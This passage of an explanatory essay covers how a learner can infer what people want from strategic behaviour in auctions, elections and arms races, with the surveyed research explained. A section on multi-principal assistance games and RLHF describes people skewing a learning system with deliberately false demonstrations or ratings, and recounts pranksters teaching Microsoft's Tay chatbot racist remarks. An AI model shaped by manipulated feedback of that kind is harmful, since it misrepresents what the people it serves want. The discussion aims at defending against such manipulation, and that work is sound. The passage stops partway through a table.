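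The budget rule accounts for most of the efficiency. If a good is worth 10 to a buyer and costs a seller 4, the rule only allows them to trade at a price between 4 and 10, so every trade produces a gain. Buyers who value the good highly can also bid more, so they are more likely to find a seller. Random traders did much worse without the rule. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten later showed that even with the rule, random traders' average price can differ from the equilibrium price for some supply and demand curves, so a learner could sometimes detect them from prices. But high efficiency alone is not evidence that the traders were clever, greedy or even trying to make a profit. Individual bids are better evidence of what a good is worth to a trader.

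### Whether markets change people

Markets might also change what people want, a possibility Rousseau accused Hobbes of overlooking. Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested this in 2013 with surplus laboratory mice that would otherwise have been killed. Among people deciding alone, about 46 per cent took €10 and let a mouse die rather than refuse the money and save it. In a market where a buyer and a seller could share €20 by agreeing to a mouse's death, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less. With several buyers and sellers, the figure was 76 per cent.

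These choices don't establish that the market changed anyone's values. A seller may have cared about the mouse as much as before but felt less responsible because a buyer had also agreed to the deal. To find out, researchers would have to test people again after they had left the market. The comparison was also flawed because the traders had ten rounds and the people deciding alone had only one. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir reproduced the original result but found a similar decline when people made the individual decision repeatedly, without a market.

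In 2023, Christoph Huber and colleagues published the results of 45 experiments on competition and moral behaviour, each designed by a different research team, with about 18,000 participants in total. On average, competition made people behave slightly worse, but the size of the effect varied considerably with the design.

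## Auctions, where known rules let a learner recover what bidders want

Auctions are close to the best case for a value learner because their rules are public. In the simplest kind, the winner gets the object and pays a known price, and the losers get nothing and pay nothing. A bidder's payoffs therefore depend on only one unknown number, the object's worth to her. By comparison, Ana and Ben had eight unknown payoffs between them in the platform game.

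### From bids to values

In a first-price auction, everyone submits a secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. A bidder who bids her full value gains nothing even when she wins, so bidders shade their bids, or bid less than the object is worth to them. A learner that treated bids as values would underestimate how much everyone wants the object.

Suppose that Ana and Ben are bidding for an old bicycle. Each knows what it is worth to them, and knows only that its worth to the other is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If Ben always bids half his value, his bids fall evenly between 0 and 0.5, and a bid of b from Ana beats him with probability 2b. If the bicycle is worth v to her, her average gain is

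(v − b) × 2b,

which is largest when b is half of v. Bidding half is therefore the best response to a rival who bids half, and the two strategies form an equilibrium. If Ana values the bicycle at 0.8, she bids 0.4.

A learner sees only the 0.4. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions*, gave economists a way to work back from it:

value = b + G(b) / ((n − 1) × g(b)).

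Here n is the number of bidders, G(b) is the share of all bids below b, and g(b) is the density of bids at b, or how thickly they cluster there. If Ana had bid slightly more, she would have paid a little extra whenever she won, which happens with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹. She would also have turned a few losses into wins, each worth v − b. At her best bid these two effects cancel, and solving for v gives the formula.

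In the example, G(b) is 2b, g(b) is 2 and n is 2, so the value is b + 2b/2, or 2b. Ana's bid of 0.4 therefore gives the correct value, 0.8. The learner estimates G and g from a record of bids and applies the formula to each bid, without having to solve for the equilibrium or know that values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Guerre and colleagues prove that enough bids determine the whole distribution of values, whatever its shape. *Structural Models of Auctions* explains that the correction is large where bids are sparse and shrinks toward zero as the number of bidders grows.

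This works much better than in Chicken, partly because Ana had more options. She could have bid a cent more or a cent less, and she preferred 0.4 to both. The first comparison puts an upper bound on her value and the second a lower bound. Because the two bounds nearly meet, the learner gets an equation instead of the inequality it got in Chicken.

The formula needs several assumptions:

- The learner knows the rules and the number of bidders.
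- Values are independent and private. Ana's value says nothing about Ben's, and hers wouldn't change if she learned his. (Companies bidding for an oil field break this assumption, because each company's estimate of the oil is news to the others.)
- The bidders are in equilibrium.
- Each bidder cares only about her own average gain. She doesn't mind risk, and she has no interest in what a rival gets.

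In a second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Ana's bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so she does best to bid exactly what the bicycle is worth to her, and a learner can read her value from her bid without a formula. Online advertising markets used this rule widely, but an auctioneer can secretly inflate the second-highest bid. According to *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* (2025), major exchanges, including Google's, have since moved to first-price auctions. Advertisers there usually don't know who their competitors are, which makes the equilibrium assumption hard to believe.

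### Advertisers who are still learning

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, drop the equilibrium assumption. They study search advertising, where companies bid for places beside the search results and pay when somebody clicks. They assume instead that an advertiser learns well enough to have little regret, meaning that no single fixed bid would have earned it much more over the whole period than the bids it made. They don't need to know how the advertiser learns or what it believes about its rivals.

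Every bid that the advertiser might have made gives one inequality:

value per click × extra clicks ≤ extra cost + regret.

A company with no regret values a click at no more than 80 cents if a higher bid would have brought it 10 more clicks a day for another $8. It values a click at no less than 50 cents if a lower bid would have lost it 10 clicks a day and saved $5. Allowing a regret of $1 a day widens the range to between 40 and 90 cents. The result is a set of pairs, each combining a value with the regret it implies. Estimating this set takes only slightly more data than estimating a value under the equilibrium assumption.

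Nekipelov and colleagues applied this to a week of bids from nine advertisers on Microsoft's search engine Bing, who all changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour. For each ad, the researchers chose the value that implied the least regret relative to earnings. Advertisers commonly bid as much as 40 per cent below these values. For almost 30 per cent of the ads, some value implied practically no regret. For the others, the shortfall against the best fixed bid ranged from nothing to about 40 per cent, which suggests that many advertisers were still experimenting.

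Nobody knows what a click was worth to those companies, so nobody can check whether the estimates from the Bing data were right. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) used simulated ad auctions in which they had assigned values to the human players. They compared those values with the estimates from the regret method and from the older equilibrium methods. They found a bias that depended on the player's type, which in an auction usually means the player's value.

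### The same bidder against weaker rivals

The rewards learned in Chicken failed when the opponent changed, and Fu and colleagues ran a similar test with auctions. Four simulated bidders competed in first-price auctions. Their values varied from one auction to the next, averaging 1 for the first bidder and 1.33, 1.66 and 2 for the others. After learning from these auctions, the methods bid on behalf of the first bidder against rivals whose average values were each 1 lower than before. The table gives the average earnings.

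| Bidding strategy | Original rivals | Weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal: uses the bidder's true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Infers a single number, the average value | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Infers a flexible reward with a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Copies the strategy from the original auctions | 0.208 | 0.386 |

The learner that inferred a single number earned nearly as much as the ideal bidder in both settings. The neural network earned 13 per cent less than the ideal bidder against the original rivals and 21 per cent less against the weaker ones, where it did no better than plain copying.

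The two learners applied the same inference method to the same bids, but the researchers had given them different information. The first learner already had the formula for a bidder's payoff, value minus price for the winner and nothing for everyone else, and only one value in that formula fitted the play. The neural network also had to find the formula, and many reward functions that fit play against strong rivals mispredict play against weak ones. Fu and colleagues likewise credit the restriction to a known formula. The part of the reward that carried over to new rivals therefore came mostly from the researchers, and it was correct because they had also programmed the bidders to seek that payoff.

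Human bidders may have other motives, such as spite, fear or love of winning. If a learner can estimate only one number, that number will include the effects of any such motives.

### Why people bid too much

Laboratory experiments can expose this error, because researchers tell each participant what the object is worth and pay that amount to the winner. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) cites an experiment by Holt and Sherman with two bidders and evenly spread values, as in Ana and Ben's auction. Participants bid about two thirds of their value instead of half. Guerre and colleagues' formula would double each bid and put every value a third too high.

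The most popular explanation is risk aversion. A risk-averse bidder gives up part of the possible gain to make winning more likely. If a gain of t is worth the square root of t to each bidder, both bid two thirds of their value.

Morgan and colleagues propose spite. In their model, losing bidders have a rivalry weight k towards the winner. With two bidders and evenly spread values, the equilibrium bid is

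(1 + k) / (2 + k) × value,

which is one half at k = 0 and two thirds at k = 1. In the simulated football match, k had no effect on play because the total was fixed. In an auction, every extra cent that the winner pays leaves both bidders' pockets and goes to the seller, so k can change how people bid.

A learner can't tell from the bids in a first-price auction whether spite or risk aversion explains them. Morgan and colleagues prove that for every degree of spite, some degree of risk aversion produces identical bids, regardless of how many bidders there are or how their values vary.

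The third explanation is that people enjoy winning. Morgan and colleagues reject this for Holt and Sherman's data, because a fixed bonus for winning would raise all bids by the same amount, whereas the participants overbid in proportion to their values. But the enjoyment might grow with the prize. If winning adds a third to whatever the object is worth, the bids again come to two thirds of the value. The formula would then correctly estimate what winning the bicycle is worth to Ana but overestimate what the bicycle itself is worth to her, and an assistant that relied on the estimate might overpay for the same bicycle in a shop.

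Second-price auctions can separate the three. The table assumes two bidders of the same kind, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Bidder | First-price bid, value 0.3 | First-price bid, value 0.9 | Second-price bid, value 0.3 | Second-price bid, value 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about average gain | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Dislikes risk | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Spiteful (k = 1) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
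| Enjoys winning (adds a third) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Risk aversion does not change bids in a second-price auction, since bidding one's value is best however the rival bids. A spiteful bidder bids above her value because, if she loses, her bid sets the price her rival pays. She overbids most when her value is low, because then she will probably lose.

People bid above their values in second-price experiments, which suggests that risk aversion isn't the whole explanation. Spite can also explain why they do this far less in English auctions, where the price rises openly until one bidder is left. While three or more people are still bidding, a bidder who drops out doesn't set the final price, so even a spiteful bidder has no reason to stay in beyond her value until only one rival remains.

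Confusion is a serious alternative to spite as an explanation for overbidding. A person who bids too much in a sealed second-price auction loses money only if the next bid falls between her value and her bid, so she may never notice the mistake. It is easier to notice in an English auction, where she watches the price pass her value. Morgan and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain why people overbid to begin with. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* describes a more direct test, in which bidders knew one another's values. The results broadly fit the theory's prediction that a spiteful bidder will overbid when she knows her rival has the higher value, and that the rival will bid lower in return.

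If some bidders are spiteful, a learner has to correct the formula. Rearranging Morgan and colleagues' equilibrium condition gives

value = b + G(b) / ((1 + k) × (n − 1) × g(b)).

A bidder with k = 1 and one rival bids like an indifferent bidder with two rivals. Suppose two people's bids are spread evenly between 0 and two thirds, and one of them bids 0.4. The object is worth 0.8 to her if she is indifferent to the other bidder, 0.6 if k = 1, and 1.2 if she is mildly altruistic, with k = −0.5. The bids fit all three combinations of value and k equally well, just as Ana's early mornings fitted more than one value for the seat.

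The correction also assumes that everyone has the same k, which seems unlikely. Kimbrough, whose team found spite while studying overbidding in online auctions, told Live Science's *The Science of Spite Explained* that people either "go all out" or aren't spiteful at all. If so, an average k would describe hardly any of them. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) summarises work in which Sharma and Sandholm showed that when bidders differ in spite, the object may go to someone who values it less than the loser does, so a learner could be wrong even about who wanted it most.

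Outside the laboratory, a positive k may be only a means to an end. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham note in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* that a company in a closed market is likely to gain later from a competitor's loss today. A phone company that drives up the price of a rival's radio licence leaves the rival less money for the next one. In the terms used here, that is strategic rivalry, though in a single auction the bids would look the same as spiteful ones.

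### Paying to win nothing

To find out whether people want to win for its own sake, researchers can remove the prize. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviews experiments with a contest that works like a raffle. Each player buys as many tickets as she likes, one ticket wins the prize, and nobody gets her money back. With n players who care only about their average earnings, each should spend

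(n − 1) / n² × the prize,

which is 22.5 when four players compete for 120. Real players spend much more. The median excess across the studies was 72 per cent, and 28 of the 30 found significant overspending. Risk aversion can't be the reason, because in this kind of contest it leads people to spend less.

Some of the excess comes from mistakes. In one experiment, Sheremeta gave players either 60 or 40 to spend in the same contest for 120. A player who chose at random would spend 30 on average with the larger budget and 20 with the smaller. Actual spending averaged 29.3 and 21.0, although the calculating player's 22.5 was affordable in both cases. (People with more money may also simply be freer with it.)

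In 2010, Sheremeta had people play 30 rounds of the four-player contest for a prize of 120 and then one more for a prize of zero. He told them that they would have to pay their bids and that the winner would get no money. More than 40 per cent still bid. Those who bid more for the prize of zero also tended to have bid more for the prize of 120, with a correlation of 0.31. Several later studies replicated the findings, including one by Mago and colleagues in which 51 per cent of people showed a positive value for winning itself.

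Neither gain nor safety can explain these payments, since the bidders had nothing to gain and a rival's victory would have cost them nothing. The experiment is therefore some of the most direct evidence that part of human rivalry is intrinsic. Sheremeta mentions two other possible explanations. People may have felt obliged to bid because the experimenter had asked them to, and those who misunderstood the earlier contests may have misunderstood this one too. Thirty rounds of bidding could also have made bidding a habit.

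The payments aren't evidence of spite as k measures it, because when the prize is zero, Ana's spending can't change what anyone else earns. Under the formula, she does best to spend nothing, whatever the value of k. The people who paid seem to have wanted to come first, a desire for rank that Hobbes would have called glory. Mago and colleagues looked separately for a desire to earn more than others by fitting a model to behaviour in the contests with a prize, and 67 per cent of people behaved as if they had it.

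It is also unclear whether the pleasure of winning depends on beating someone, since people can enjoy winning at patience, which they play alone. Masiliunas and colleagues found that people overspent less against computers whose moves they knew in advance, but knowing the moves also makes the contest easier to understand, which could itself reduce overspending. A contest with no prize against an unpredictable machine would be a cleaner test.

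People who try to win a contest may also prefer to avoid it. Sheremeta describes experiments by Kimbrough and colleagues in which two people could flip a coin for the prize instead of competing. They often chose the coin, even when one of them was stronger or when the result wasn't binding. An assistant that had seen only their bids would have had no reason to suggest a coin flip.

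## Elections, where candidates with different aims make the same promises

The winner of an election gets an office and some control over policy. One candidate may want the office and another the policy. In the simplest model of elections, a candidate's promises contain no information about which of the two the candidate wants, even though a learner would probably look at promises first.

### Two candidates on a line

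Anthony Downs set out this model in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Policies, such as tax levels, lie on a line from 0 to 1. Two candidates each promise a policy, and the winner carries out their promise. Each voter has a favourite point on the line and votes for the candidate whose promise is nearer to it. The median voter's favourite is 0.5, with as many voters below it as above. A coin toss settles ties.

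In Downs's model, candidates care only about winning. If one promises 0.4, the other can promise 0.5 and win the votes of everyone above 0.45, who make up more than half of voters. Only a promise of 0.5 cannot be beaten this way, so both candidates make it.

Now take two candidates who care only about policy. Left wants 0.2, Right wants 0.8, and each is worse off the further the policy is from that point. Duggan and Fey (2004), in *Electoral Competition with Policy-Motivated Candidates*, write the value to a candidate of promising x when the opponent promises y as

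P × u(x) + (1 − P) × u(y),

where P is the candidate's chance of winning and u is what a policy is worth to that candidate. Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that such candidates also end up at 0.5, provided they know where the median is. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose both promise what they want. Since 0.2 and 0.8 are equally far from the median, a coin decides. By promising 0.21 instead, Left wins for certain and no longer risks getting 0.8.
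2. Right now faces a policy of 0.21, so Right promises 0.78 and wins. Each reply of this kind brings the winning promise closer to 0.5.
3. The replies can't stop early. If the winning promise is 0.4, for example, Right can win with 0.59.
4. If only one candidate promises 0.5, that candidate wins, but could also have won with a promise slightly nearer to their own favourite.
5. When both promise 0.5, neither can gain by moving. If Left goes back to 0.4, Right wins and the policy is still 0.5.

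The result holds only if the candidates want to move policy in opposite directions. If both wanted 0.8, both could promise 0.8 and neither would have a reason to move. The possible policies must also lie on a single line. Duggan and Fey explain that office-seekers almost never have a stable pair of promises when there are two or more separate issues, and they prove that the same is true of policy-seekers when there are three or more.

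Where the result holds, a promise of 0.5 is good evidence of what voters want but no evidence of what the candidate wants. A learner that treated promises as the candidates' own preferences would wrongly conclude that both candidates are moderates. Competition hides the candidates' aims much as it hid competing sellers' concern for fairness.

Running for office doesn't show a love of power either. *Polarization and pandering in common interest elections* (2022) points out that candidates who want to control policy have to win first. Once both candidates promise 0.5, Left gets the same policy whoever wins. Left keeps its promise at 0.5 only because Right could otherwise move to 0.7 and still win. In Hobbes's terms, Left's motive is closer to safety than to glory, and the same may be true of states that seek power. If both candidates want only the office, they are competing for a fixed prize,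 and their promises don't reveal the rivalry weight k.

### What different promises reveal

Real candidates often promise different things. Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani note that candidates still make the same promises if they care about policy but know what voters want, or if they care only about office but are unsure what voters want. Their promises can differ when they both care about policy and are unsure what voters want.

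Suppose the median is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and each candidate's loss is proportional to the distance between the policy and the candidate's ideal. Left then promises 0.4 and Right 0.6. Left could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent by promising 0.5, but the average policy would rise from 0.5 to 0.525, which Left likes less. Promising 0.3 would also raise the average to 0.525, because Left would win only a quarter of the time.

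The table compares four pairs of candidates. "Office worth 0.1" means that a candidate would accept a policy 0.1 further from their favourite in return for holding office. The last column gives the policy each would carry out after a single election if nothing forced them to keep their promises.

| What the candidates want | Promises, median known | Promises, median uncertain | Policy if promises don't bind |
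|---|---|---|---|
| Office only | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Anything |
| Policies of 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Policies of 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Policies of 0.2 and 0.8, office worth 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

In this model, a gap between the candidates' promises shows that they care about policy, but its size is a poor guide to how much they care or which policies they prefer. The gap equals the width of the uncertainty minus the value of office, up to the distance between the candidates' preferred policies. A gap of 0.1 could therefore come from candidates with accurate polls who care only about policy, or from candidates with less accurate polls who also value holding office. The second and third pairs make the same promises, although one pair has more extreme preferences.

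*Polarization and pandering in common interest elections* describes another reason candidates may differ. In its model, voters share an interest, and candidates polarise because courting the centre wins them little.

The last column is the most informative, because the winner does what he or she wants. Alberto Alesina argued in 1988 that a politician who cares about policy has no reason to keep a moderate promise after winning if there is only one election. If elections are repeated, the politician may keep the promise to protect a reputation. But if nobody expects compromise, there is no reputation to protect, and each winner can keep doing what they want.

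### Close elections as an experiment

Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, examined whether members of the US House of Representatives compromise or do as they like. If voters force candidates to compromise, a candidate with weak support should have to compromise more than one with strong support, whereas strength of support should make no difference if voters merely choose between two people with fixed views.

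A safe Democrat in Massachusetts probably has different views from a struggling Democrat in Alabama, so comparing strong candidates with weak ones directly would be misleading. Lee and colleagues therefore looked at districts where the Democrat had won between 48 and 52 per cent of the vote. Luck largely decides such races, and the winning party then has the advantage of holding the seat at the next election, so close races give one party extra strength almost at random.

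The researchers measured legislators' positions with scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that rates members from 0 to 100 on about 20 important votes in each two-year Congress. A higher score means a more liberal record. They had 915 close results from 1946 to 1995, and the calculation has three steps:

1. Where a Democrat had narrowly won, the member elected at the *next* election scored 21.2 points higher than where a Democrat had narrowly lost.
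2. Part of this difference arises because that next member was more likely to be a Democrat. The chance was 0.48 higher, and Democrats who won close races scored 47.6 points more than Republicans who did. Multiplying the two gives 22.8 points.
3. Subtracting 22.8 from 21.2 leaves −1.6 points for any change in how candidates behaved because they were stronger or weaker. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

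Districts on either side of the 50 per cent line had similar voting scores before the close election, as we would expect if luck decided it. The result also held in each decade and with other measures of voting. Button (2018) repeated the analysis with newer methods and data up to 2012, and found the same result.

A learner could take this as a reason to trust votes in Congress more than promises. Still, the votes may not show what a legislator personally wants. Party leaders and interest groups also pressure members, and primary elections may select candidates whose views suit the party. Lee and colleagues take candidates' views as given. Nearly all the people they compare also had another election to think about, so the comparison measures the effect of being somewhat safer, which may differ from the effect of having no voters left to please.

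### Politicians who can't stand again

Term limits remove the pressure to win re-election. But politicians who last long enough to reach the limit may be more capable than those who lost earlier, so a fair test compares the same people before and during their final term.

In 14 US states with term limits, legislators do less in their last permitted term. They miss about 12.7 per cent of votes instead of 10, sponsor about 1.6 fewer bills, from an average of 27, and do about 8 per cent less committee work. These figures allow for changes among colleagues who could still run. Some of the drop in committee work may come from party leaders giving seats to members with a future. But legislators' votes don't become systematically more extreme or more moderate. *Distributive Politics and Electoral Incentives* (Aidt and Shvets, 2011) found that legislators in seven states also bring less state money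 to their districts when they can't run again.

A learner that watched only the earlier terms would overestimate how much these legislators like sponsoring bills and winning money for their districts, but it would misjudge their politics less.

A study of the US House reached a different conclusion. After a November election, members who have lost their seats sometimes return for a final session and vote on the same bills as colleagues who kept theirs. Schönenberger (2024), in *Out of Office, Out of Step?*, compared how each member's voting changed among those who had narrowly lost and those of the same party who had narrowly won. The losers moved towards the extremes, Democrats to the left and Republicans to the right. The shift was larger among those whose seats had been less secure beforehand, which fits the idea that needing votes had held them back. Schönenberger considered and rejected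 the explanation that the losers were just angry.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that members of the House simply vote as they like. Both could be true if having any election ahead restrains members, while a few points of extra safety make little difference. State legislators may shift less because voters know less about their positions. I would give more weight to evidence from politicians who no longer have an incentive to please voters than to evidence from those whose incentive is slightly weaker, though even a defeated politician may want to please a potential employer.

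### Ballots that hide a favourite

Voters also respond to what others are doing. Suppose 100 people use plurality voting to choose among three candidates, Blue, Green and Red. Each person votes for one, and whoever gets the most votes wins. The table gives the voters' true rankings, best first, and three ways they might vote.

| Voters | True ranking | Everyone votes honestly | Green looks hopeless | Red looks hopeless |
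|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Blue, Green, Red | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| 31 | Red, Green, Blue | Red | Red | Green |
| 29 | Green, Red, Blue | Green | Red | Green |
| **Winner** | | **Blue, with 40** | **Red, with 60** | **Green, with 60** |

If everyone votes honestly, Blue wins although 60 of the 100 voters rank Blue last. If polls suggest that Green has no chance, Green's supporters can stop Blue by voting for Red. A learner that treats those ballots as honest will infer that 60 people like Red best and nobody likes Green best. Only 31 people actually like Red best, and 69 prefer Green to Red. An assistant that relied on the ballots might drop Green's policies, although Green would beat either rival in a two-way race.

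With a different poll, the same 100 people could elect Green and give Red no votes. In both cases, no voter could change the winner by switching alone, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria. A learner can safely infer only that a sensible voter who votes for Red doesn't rank Red last, because voting for one's last choice can never help.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A better voting rule might seem to solve this. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that the options are very limited. Take any rule that asks each of a finite number of voters for a strict ranking of the options, accepts every possible combination of rankings, and always returns one option without using chance. If at least three options can win, then at least one of these is true:

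- The rule is a dictatorship. There is one voter whose favourite, among the options that can win, always wins.
- The rule is open to manipulation. For some combination of true rankings, some voter can get an option she prefers by submitting a false ranking while the others submit their true ones.

The theorem doesn't show that opportunities to manipulate are common or that voters notice them. It also doesn't apply to every election. With two options, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. If officials draw one ballot at random and elect the person it names, everyone does best to name their favourite. A learner could then take the 100 ballots at face value, but Blue would have a 40 per cent chance of winning.

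A third way out is to restrict the rankings that people can have. In the example, the candidates fit on a line running from Red through Green to Blue, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. A rule could ask each person for a favourite point and choose the median, which here is Green. On Downs's line, a voter at 0.3 can't pull a median of 0.5 towards her by claiming to want 0.1, since she is already below it, and claiming to want 0.7 could only push it further away. This works if the learner knows that people's wants fit on a line, but often it won't know that.

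### People who know that a machine is learning

In the cases so far, people have been responding to each other, and the learner has only observed them. If people know that the learner will act on what it learns from them, they have a reason to mislead it too.

An assistance game models a robot that tries to serve a person whose wants it doesn't know at first. With one person, both sides have the same goal, so the person gains by teaching the robot well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different wants, each of whom would like the robot to favour their own. Their demonstrations work like votes, so Gibbard's theorem applies. If people care little about the demonstration itself, any non-random rule that gives each person a best demonstration whatever the others do must either let one person choose the outcome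 or allow only two outcomes.

In a simplified case, Ana and Ben share a gardening robot that works ten hours a week. Ana wants it to spend 6 of them on vegetables, and Ben wants 2. The robot watches each of them garden for a week and then copies the average. If both are honest, it spends 4 hours on vegetables. But Ana can get her 6 hours by spending all 10 on vegetables herself, since the average of 10 and 2 is 6. Ben's best reply is to spend none, which brings the average down to 5. Neither can then do better by changing their own hours. Their behaviour now suggests that Ana wants only vegetables and Ben wants none. Competition has made two fairly moderate people look extreme, which is the opposite of its effect on Downs's line, where it made two people with strong views look moderate.

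A common form of IRL behaves much like this robot. It pools the demonstrations and finds a reward whose behaviour matches their average features, such as hours spent on each task. With N people, someone who wants to steer it should get as close as possible to showing

N × what she wants the robot to do − the total of what the others show.

Fickinger and colleagues tested this on a small grid with two simulated people, the second of whom valued two of the grid's three features. The second person did best by being honest when the first valued one of the same features, but did better with a misleading demonstration when the first valued only the remaining feature. In a second paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Critch and colleagues prove that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration in polynomial time, so the learner can't rely on such demonstrations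 being too hard to compute.

A real example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. It learned from users' messages, and in less than a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks, partly by sending it extreme ones.

### Making a false demonstration expensive

The remedy in the second paper is to learn from acts that matter to the people who perform them. A person then maximises

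β × the value of her own demonstration + the value of what the robot does afterwards,

where β is the weight she gives to the demonstration. Ana would have to eat what she grew during the week, so ten hours of vegetables would cost her something. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, Fickinger and colleagues prove that honesty is always best once β is above M. In a one-step task the reason is simple: a false choice costs at least β, and changing what the robot does can gain at most M.

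A smaller β can also help. Take a plurality vote with three voters and three options, worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to Ana. The other two voters choose her second and third favourites. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. Switching to her second favourite secures 0.4, so she switches when β is 0. When β is 1, she also receives the value of the option she votes for, which makes honesty worth 0.83 and switching 0.80. Raising β from 0 to 1 reduces the share of Ana's possible values for which her best vote depends on the other votes from one third to one ninth.

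This condition can be hard to meet. In the grid simulation, the second person had reason to be honest only when β was above 100. The balance is the opposite for a robot that will act for years after a week of demonstrations. Even when acts involve a sacrifice, people may still be responding to rivals. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have been safe reading people's work accounts. It would have seen fewer racist jokes there, but it would also have learned how people write when their employer can see them.

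### Feedback for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method developers use to train language models, has the same weakness. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. A rater who wants the model to take her side on an issue could judge answers as though she held stronger views than she does.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a condition that would remove this temptation. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model she likes better by labelling as though she had different preferences, whatever data the other raters supply. A looser version lets her gain at most a small amount ε. The definition assumes that a rater chooses which preferences to imitate before she sees any answers. If she could change individual labels afterwards, manipulation would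 be hard to distinguish from an attempt to correct for chance errors in her own labels.

The paper assumes that the raters are representative of the people the model will serve, which strategyproofness does not ensure. If people with strong views on an issue were more eager than others to become raters, the model could learn the wrong balance of preferences even if every label were honest.

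## Arms races and war, where fear can be read as aggression

A government that buys tanks may want its neighbour's land or fear losing its own. Hobbes thought that fear could drive even modest people to expand, and political scientists call the same problem between states the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as the problem that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe.

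Householders can usually protect themselves without threatening their neighbours, for example by putting bars on their windows. But the navy that Britain needed to protect its shipping could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a stronger German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right, because Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British often forgot that the British navy was a threat to German colonies and trade.

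### Arming out of fear

In this example, two neighbouring states, Upland and Lowland, each choose whether to arm. Arming reduces a state's payoff by 40. Being the only one without weapons reduces it by 100, and being the only one with them adds 4. Upland's payoff is listed first.

| | Lowland doesn't arm | Lowland arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Upland doesn't arm** | 0, 0 | −100, −36 |
| **Upland arms** | −36, −100 | −40, −40 |

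Upland and Lowland both like it best when neither arms. But each does better to arm if it thinks there is more than a three in eight chance that the other will. As in the stag hunt, there is one equilibrium where trust keeps both states unarmed and another where fear leads both to arm. A learner that sees two armed states and doesn't account for fear will conclude that each wanted an advantage over the other.

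Governments can also overlook the outcome they would like best. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author worked out what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and recommended building. He never mentioned that neither might build. Like the shopper who missed the cheaper peanuts, he considered fewer options than he had. A learner that assumed he had considered them all would infer that Britain preferred a race to leaving the border alone.

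### How a few hostile states can arm everyone

In the table, each government knows what the other wants. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) uses payoffs of the same form, but the cost of arming differs from state to state, and each government knows only its own.

Suppose the costs are spread evenly from 0 to 80. A state with a cost below 4 arms whatever its neighbour does, because being ahead is worth more to it than the weapons cost. These states make up 5 per cent of the total. The rest would rather that nobody armed, but they reason as follows:

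1. There is at least a 5 per cent chance that the neighbour will arm. Against that risk, weapons are worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 4, or 8.8, so any state with a cost below 8.8 arms. That is 11 per cent of states.
2. The chance of facing weapons is therefore at least 11 per cent, which makes them worth about 14.6. Now 18 per cent of states arm.
3. Repeating the step raises the share to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 per cent.

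All this happens in the governments' heads before anyone has bought a weapon. They then all arm at once, although 95 per cent of them would have stayed unarmed if they had been sure of their neighbour. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this is the only equilibrium, however rare the hostile states are, if for every cost c

(share of states with costs below c) × (loss from being the only one unarmed) ≥ c.

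The condition fails when few states have fairly low costs. If 5 per cent of states had costs below 4 and nearly all the others had costs above 40, the reasoning would stop at the first step, because nobody would pay 40 for weapons worth 8.8. The reasoning also fails to start if everyone knows what one of the two governments wants.

When every state arms, a learner that sees one state arm learns nothing about whether it is hostile, and the chance that it belongs to the hostile 5 per cent is still 5 per cent. Even the states in that group may not be hostile. Baliga and Sjöström point out that a state's low cost could reflect cheap access to materials or a private benefit, such as a leader's enjoyment of the prestige of nuclear weapons or the need to please an important group at home. None of these requires a positive rivalry weight k.

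### What an arsenal is evidence of

Usually some safety-seeking states arm and others don't. Let q be the share that do. If 20 per cent of states are greedy and greedy states always arm, then

chance that an armed state is greedy = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × q).

| Share of safety-seekers that arm (q) | Chance that an armed state is greedy |
|---|---|
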